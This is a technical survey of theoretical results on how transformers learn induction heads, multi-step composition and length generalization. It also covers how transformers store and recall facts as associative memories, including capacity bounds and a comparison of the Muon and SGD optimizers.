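D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, object that Nichani's task uses a fixed graph, while in natural language the dependencies between tokens change with the context. They construct a three-layer transformer that selects the right structure for each prompt. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, criticize the view that induction heads count exact matches. With ten symbols and a dependence on the last three tokens, there are a thousand possible contexts. A short prompt never repeats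 most of them, and pure counting gives zero probability to anything unseen. They show that at moderate attention weights the same circuit also uses partial matches, whose weight grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. A start-of-sequence token can also add a constant to every count. Both are classical smoothing methods, and trained transformers used them. The circuit counts only exact matches in the limit of very large weights, which Nichani's theorem approaches as sequences grow.

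Counting also misses relationships between different rows of the transition rule. In one experiment in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of states from two independent chains. The code was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer transformers was about 0.14 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true source. This gap was slightly larger than the 0.124 bits for a method that did not use the pair structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training had a gap of 0.040 bits, close to the optimal 0.038.

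Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time an induction head takes to appear in their simplified model grows with the square of the context length. Training in this model stays within a 19-dimensional part of the weight space, and only three of those dimensions matter for the induction head. Some in-context tasks lead to a different circuit, such as the pairwise attention pattern that Huang and colleagues found for factual recall.

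### Composing many steps

An induction head performs a single lookup, but many questions need several in a row. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model must already have learned that a quarterback plays football.

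They formalize this as k-fold composition. The prompt contains k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ of N items and a starting item x. Another k permutations π₁, …, πₖ are the same for every prompt but never appear in it, so the model has to learn them. The answer is the item reached by applying π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on up to σₖ.

A transformer can do this without a separate layer for each step. The first layer computes one hop, a hidden permutation followed by a visible one, for every item at every stage. Each later layer joins two neighboring stretches of hops of equal length, doubling the number of hops covered. When k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough, so five layers can compute 16 hops.

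Such weights are very hard to find from examples of the full task alone. Wang and colleagues prove this in the statistical query model, where a learner sees only averages over the data, each accurate to some tolerance. Gradient descent also works from averages, so the model is a useful proxy for it. Any such learner needs either a number of queries exponential in k or a tolerance exponentially small in k. Averaging n examples gives an accuracy of about 1/√n, so in practice either the running time or the number of examples must be exponential in k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information in principle.

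The task is hard to learn because a partly correct solution does barely better than chance. Suppose N = 5 and a learner has every hidden permutation right except for one swapped pair in each. After one hop it agrees with the truth 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Each further hop halves this 40-point advantage, leaving about 0.001 percentage points after 16 hops. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal that favors such a solution over a random guess.

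*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025), which Nichani coauthored, proves a similar result for semiautomata, machines that change state with each symbol they read. It constructs N! machines, each with N states, whose final states are almost uncorrelated after about N² log N random symbols, so a statistical query learner cannot efficiently tell them apart.

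Wang and colleagues remove this obstacle by training on easier examples first, starting with one hop, then two, four and so on up to k. In the one-hop stage, averaging over random prompts cancels almost everything in the gradient except the link between each item and its image under the hidden permutation, so a single large step stores these permutations in the first layer. At every later stage, the model can already compute both halves of the path and only has to learn to join them. Each stage uses a polynomial number of examples, about k⁴N⁶.

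Training on a mixture of all these lengths also works, without any schedule. Until a layer has learned its task, its attention is uniform and its output gives the next layer no information, so the later layers receive essentially no gradient. The layers therefore learn in order, one per step. This helps explain why a model can learn a skill from a broad mix of easy and hard data when it can't learn it from the hard data alone.

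In simulations with N = 5, the staged method learned 16-fold composition and the mixed method learned 8-fold. A standard transformer trained with the Adam optimizer also learned 4-fold composition from 100,000 examples of one, two and four hops, but failed when trained on four hops alone. The theorems, however, apply only when the matrices that move information between positions are fixed and only the attention scores and output layers are trained. For N = 5 and k = 16, the bound of k⁴N⁶ is about a billion examples. Wang and colleagues describe their result as the first end-to-end guarantee on both optimization and sample size for a deep transformer.

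### Generalizing to longer sequences

Both training theorems assume sequences of a fixed length, but users often give a model longer inputs than any in its training data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that adding parameters or examples often does little to help a model handle these inputs. In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that some finite training length is enough for certain tasks, but they did not say how long it must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee gave the first bounds on that length in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025).

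They compare two idealized transformers with unlimited context, one representing the task and the other the trained model. They ask how large N must be so that if the two nearly agree on every input up to length N, they are guaranteed to nearly agree on all longer inputs. In the proof, they replace any long input with a short one that has almost the same effect on both transformers. For example, when attention simply averages tokens, only the tokens' proportions matter, so ten tokens with three ones can replace a million tokens of which 30% are ones.

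For one-layer transformers with limited numerical precision, N has to exceed two quantities. The first is polynomial in the vocabulary size, the size of the weights, the period of the position signals, the distance over which relative position matters, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The second is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. Beyond this second length, rounding leaves attention only on the highest-scoring tokens. With p = 16, that length is about 65,000 tokens for γ = 1 but over four billion for γ = 1/2. Izzo and colleagues say that attention can become this selective at shorter lengths, in which case N only has to exceed the first quantity. They observed such attention in one of their experiments.

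For a two-layer transformer, the short input must also preserve how the mix of tokens changes along the sequence. Izzo and colleagues select long random blocks of the original input and prove that some selection works. The resulting bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. For an induction head that matches the last k tokens, they estimate heuristically that a length of 1/ε raised to a power proportional to k² is enough.

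They tested these predictions on small transformers. The error leveled off as test sequences grew, and training on longer sequences lowered the plateau. The plateau was higher for tasks with larger weights, longer periods, bigger vocabularies or longer matches, as the theory predicts. The experiments support these trends but did not test the exponents. The worst-case theorems also assume that the model already fits every short input. They do not show that gradient descent achieves this fit, whereas the causal structure and composition papers prove that gradient descent learns their own tasks.

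Izzo and colleagues left deeper transformers as an open problem. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proved that if two fixed-precision transformers of any given depth agree exactly on inputs up to a computable length, they agree on all inputs. It also gives bounds for learning from a finite sample.

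## How transformers store and recall facts

The hidden permutations in the composition task never appear in the prompt, so the transformer has to store them in its weights. The same is true of facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", which are far more numerous. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in experiments that the number of facts a transformer can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that even a single-layer transformer can reach this rate. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, builds on Bietti's view of weight matrices as associative memories.

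### Storing pairs in a matrix

Suppose a memory has to store n pairs, such as countries and their capitals. Country i has a key vector vᵢ and its capital a target vector uᵢ, each with d entries. The outer product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a d × d matrix that turns vᵢ into a multiple of uᵢ. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ.

Multiplying W by vᵢ gives uᵢ times vᵢ·vᵢ, plus uₖ times vₖ·vᵢ for every other pair k. If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, the other terms are zero and the result is exactly uᵢ. But a d-dimensional space contains at most d perpendicular unit vectors, so such a memory holds at most d pairs.

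Random unit vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, with dot products of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. The output is then uᵢ plus a lot of noise, but the memory only has to identify uᵢ, not reproduce it exactly. It gives each possible target uⱼ the score uⱼ·Wvᵢ and picks the highest. The noise in a score is a sum of about n terms, each around 1/d in size and random in sign, so it grows only as √n/d. The correct target scores about 1, so it can have the highest score even when n is far larger than d.

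Nichani and colleagues proved that this sum retrieves every pair, with high probability, once d² exceeds n times a power of log n. Since the matrix has d² entries, its capacity grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss that rewards high scores for the correct targets produces exactly this matrix. The theorem requires each key to have its own target. If many keys share a target, the capacity can fall to about d.

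An MLP layer with m hidden neurons can store about md pairs, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction gives the neurons random input weights and chooses output weights that make the interference from another key proportional to a power of the two keys' dot product. Cubing, for example, leaves a matching key's dot product of 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.03 to about 0.00003. Wider layers can use higher powers. When Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory, the number of pairs each could store at 99% accuracy grew at the predicted rate.

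### Subjects, relations and answers

To model facts in text, the paper uses sequences that contain one subject, such as France, and one relation, such as "capital", hidden among random noise tokens. The model has to predict the answer. With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts. No answer belongs to two relations, just as no capital is also a president.

The attention heads filter out the noise, and either attention or the MLP can then supply the facts. In the attention-only design, the subject's vector becomes the sum of all answers about that subject, and the relation's vector becomes the sum of all its possible answers. France contributes Paris and the French president, while "capital" contributes Paris, Rome, Tokyo and so on. Only Paris appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In the MLP design, attention adds the vectors for France and "capital", and the MLP maps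 their sum to Paris.

The MLP design needs about SR weights in the MLP. The attention-only design is this efficient only when no relation has many more possible answers than there are relations. For example, 1,000 subjects and ten relations with 1,000 possible answers each make 10,000 facts. The attention-only design needs on the order of a million weights to store them, because its vectors must have about 1,000 dimensions to hold the sum of all the answers to one relation.

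Trained models of many shapes stored a number of facts proportional to their total number of weights. On one dataset with 1,024 facts, extra attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP and vice versa, as long as attention was large enough to filter out the noise. Nichani and colleagues also prove that any model needs a number of bits at least proportional to the number of facts, so no other design can store facts much more efficiently.

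That count leaves out the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, because the paper assumes they are random and fixed. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let the model learn them. In their construction, each subject's vector consists of R blocks, each holding a code for the answer to one relation, and the MLP only has to select the right block. For N subjects, each vector needs about R log N entries, and the attention and MLP weights also grow only logarithmically with N. The total number of parameters is about the same as before, because the facts are now stored in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject.

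Training finds this kind of solution when the embeddings are trainable. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for learned embeddings, while frozen random ones needed 512. With frozen embeddings, the number of weights needed again grew in proportion to the number of facts, as the earlier theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze a trained MLP, drew a new set of facts and recomputed only the subjects' vectors. The MLP retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, which would be impossible if it had stored the old ones as key–value pairs.

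They also tested five pretrained language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. A linear map could often read a subject's attributes from its vector, but it worked best about 50–80% of the way through the network and less well on the input embeddings. Earlier layers must therefore add much of this information, possibly by acting as associative memories. The test does not show how the model uses the information, so it does not establish which of the two accounts is correct.

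### Answering from the relation alone

The capacity results show that suitable weights exist. To study training, Nichani and colleagues simplify the model to one attention head without the softmax, give every token a perpendicular embedding, and let the step size of gradient descent shrink to zero. They prove that the loss falls to zero in this setting. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first goes through a stage in which it ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over all the capitals. This happens because each relation appears in many more training sequences than each subject, so the weights for relations grow first. They call this stage "hallucination" because the answer is plausible but usually wrong.

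In a simulation with 16 subjects, four relations and up to eight answers per relation, the loss leveled off at log 8, the loss from guessing evenly among eight answers, before falling to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects for these numbers, so this stage seems to occur in more cases than the proof covers. An attention head with a softmax and random embeddings also went through this stage. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found that a two-layer transformer also learned which type of answer to give before it learned the answer itself.

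A stage that ends during training cannot by itself explain a finished model's errors. Models too small to store all their facts can even make the opposite mistake. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained undersized models with learned embeddings, 78–84% of the wrong answers were true of the right subject but for the wrong relation. Such errors were about half as common in models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy.

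### The exact capacity of a linear memory

The first proof for the sum of outer products required d² to be at least Cn(log n)⁴, where C is some large constant and log is the natural logarithm. Even with C = 1, this would guarantee only about 600 pairs for d = 1,000, fewer than perpendicular vectors can hold. The simulations already suggested that n log n was the right rate. Barnfield and colleagues confirmed this rate and found the constant by proving that, for large random Gaussian embeddings, some matrix retrieves all n pairs when d² is above 2n log n, but none does when d² is below it.

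A short calculation suggests the constant. The correct score is about 1, and each competing score behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation √n/d. The largest of n such variables is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. The correct target no longer has the highest score once the largest competing score reaches 1, which happens when √(2n log n)/d = 1, or d² = 2n log n. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs. A typical competing score is then about 0.22 above or below zero, and the largest is about 4.6 times that, or about 1.

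The plain sum of outer products does not reach this limit. Its correct scores fluctuate as much as the competing ones, so among n keys some will have both a low correct score and a strong competitor. All n keys succeed only when d² is above 8n log n, which allows about 13,200 pairs for d = 1,000. To close the gap, Barnfield and colleagues store all the pairs in one block of coordinates and use a reserved block to raise the scores of the few keys that fail or nearly fail. The construction is useful for a proof but not in practice, because the reserved share of coordinates, (log n)^(−1/8), shrinks so slowly toward zero that it would still be about 74% at d = 1,000.

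For the other direction, a matrix W works only if (uᵢ − uⱼ)·Wvᵢ is positive for every key i and every wrong target j. Below the threshold, there is a weighted sum of these expressions, with positive weights, that equals zero for every W. The expressions therefore cannot all be positive, so no matrix works.

At realistic sizes, the true capacity seems higher than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is closer to d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n), which raises the estimate for d = 1,000 to about 66,700 pairs. The conjecture comes from a simpler model with independent scores. In simulations, the fitted coefficient of the log log n term was −2.97.

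Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold independently. They gave each key its own set of competing targets, which removes the correlations that make the original problem hard, and calculated the capacity with methods from statistical physics. They conjectured that the original problem has the same capacity, which Barnfield's group later proved. Giorlandino and colleagues also explain that the best matrix beats the plain sum by lifting the correct scores just above the strongest competitor instead of leaving them widely spread. For their version of the problem, they prove that limiting the matrix to half its full rank lowers the maximum n log n by only about 8%.

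The logarithm comes from requiring the memory to always rank the correct target first. If a later layer can choose among several candidates, it may be enough to retrieve a shortlist that contains the target. Barnfield and colleagues therefore train the memory to make the correct score exceed the average of its k strongest competitors, which guarantees a place in the top k. When k is a fixed share of all targets, the capacity is proportional to d², without the logarithm. For a 15% shortlist and d = 1,000, their formula allows about 290,000 pairs, with the correct target on the shortlist for all but a vanishing fraction of keys. That shortlist would contain about 44,000 targets. According to the paper's AI disclosure, ChatGPT also helped to complete and check technical estimates in the shortlist theory, run experiments and edit the text.

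### Muon and SGD

The capacity theorem concerns the best possible matrix. Kim and colleagues study how quickly training approaches it when some facts are much more common than others. They assume that the i-th most common fact has frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, which resembles the distribution of words in a language. They compare SGD with Muon, an optimizer that has performed well in training large language models.

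At the start of training, the gradient is roughly the sum of the outer products, each multiplied by its fact's frequency. A step of SGD adds this sum to the weights, and noise from the most common facts drowns out the rarer ones. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient and sets the singular values to about one. This strengthens the weak directions, which contain most of the signal from the rarer facts. With unlimited data, one step of SGD stores about d^(1/(2α)) facts and one step of Muon about d^(1+1/(2α)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is about 10 facts for SGD and 10,000 for Muon. Muon matches Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss as well as the gradient.

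Muon's advantage over SGD depends on large batches. Neither method can learn a fact that is missing from the batch, so on small batches they store about the same number. In the same example, SGD stops benefiting from larger batches at about 32 examples and Muon at about a million. The advantage also shrinks as training continues. Muon stores more than d facts in its first step and SGD needs about three steps to store that many, but after that both approach the limit of about d² at the same rate. This last result relies on an approximation in which a learned fact disappears completely from the gradient, although simulations of Muon without the approximation agreed with the result. Muon also falls behind Newton's method when the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, as they may well do in real models.

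### Recalling facts from examples in the prompt

In all of these tasks, the input specifies which fact to retrieve. In Huang and colleagues' in-context factual recall task, the model must instead infer the relation from two solved examples. Given the sum of the vectors for any two of a fact's three parts (subject, relation and answer), the model's frozen MLP returns the third. The model uses this memory twice, first to infer the relation, which it writes down, and then to get the answer from the relation and the query subject.

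Writing down intermediate results also helps with longer chains, such as "the mother of the wife of x". The constructions of Ravfogel and colleagues otherwise need one layer per step, plus either an MLP wide enough to store every fact or embeddings whose size grows exponentially with the number of steps. When the transformer writes down each intermediate result, one layer and much smaller embeddings are enough.

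In Huang's task, retrieving the answer is easy because attention only has to pick out the query subject, but inferring the relation is harder. Attention adds up the vectors in the prompt, which can erase the information about which answer belongs to which subject. In the paper's example, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. The correct answer to the prompt "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob → ?" is therefore Bob's birthplace. But if the first four tokens get equal attention, their sum is the same as for "Jack → New York, Alice → Boston", so the model cannot distinguish "born in" from "worked in".

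The solution is a pairwise attention pattern, in which both tokens in one example get the same weight and both tokens in the other get a different one. If v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the weights on Jack, Boston, Alice and New York, then the correct relation scores higher than the confusing one by an amount proportional to (v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄). This product is zero when all the weights are equal and 0.09 when they are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Evening out the weights within each pair never reduces the gap, which is why training pulls them together.

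An induction head could not solve this task because neither Bob nor his birthplace, Chicago, appears earlier in the prompt for it to copy. Here attention only identifies the relation, and the MLP supplies the answer.

Because the two examples play the same role, gradient descent does not favor either at first. It reaches a saddle point, where the four tokens have equal weight and the gradient is zero. A small random change to the weights then breaks the tie. Huang and colleagues prove that training ends in the exact pairwise pattern for three subjects, three answers and all six possible relations between them. Their general theorem, which has the polylogarithmic sample bound, instead uses a low softmax temperature to magnify small differences in score. Attention then gives more weight to one pair but does not reach the exact pattern.

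In the experiments, the model often learned to infer the relation from eight training sequences, and once it had the relation, it always retrieved the correct answer. Such a small number is less surprising given that the facts are already in the MLP and only 13 attention scores matter, six for the first step and seven for the second. The pairwise pattern also appeared with three examples in the prompt instead of two.

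Vasudeva and colleagues studied a similar task without building the memory by hand. They pretrained a two-layer transformer on descriptions of 256 subjects with eight attributes each, where the filler tokens before an attribute indicated its type. The model learned the facts but almost never answered correctly when the prompt contained only pairs of subjects and attributes. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could answer them for the other half. Fine-tuning on examples that still had a few filler tokens also worked. The fine-tuned model represented the examples' shared attribute type in a few dimensions, and these representations became more distinct as the number of examples grew.

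This supports the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model how to reach facts it already has. But it does not test the pairwise pattern because, as Huang and colleagues point out, each answer in Vasudeva and colleagues' task belongs to only one relation. The model can therefore identify the relation from a single answer, without tracking which subject it came with.
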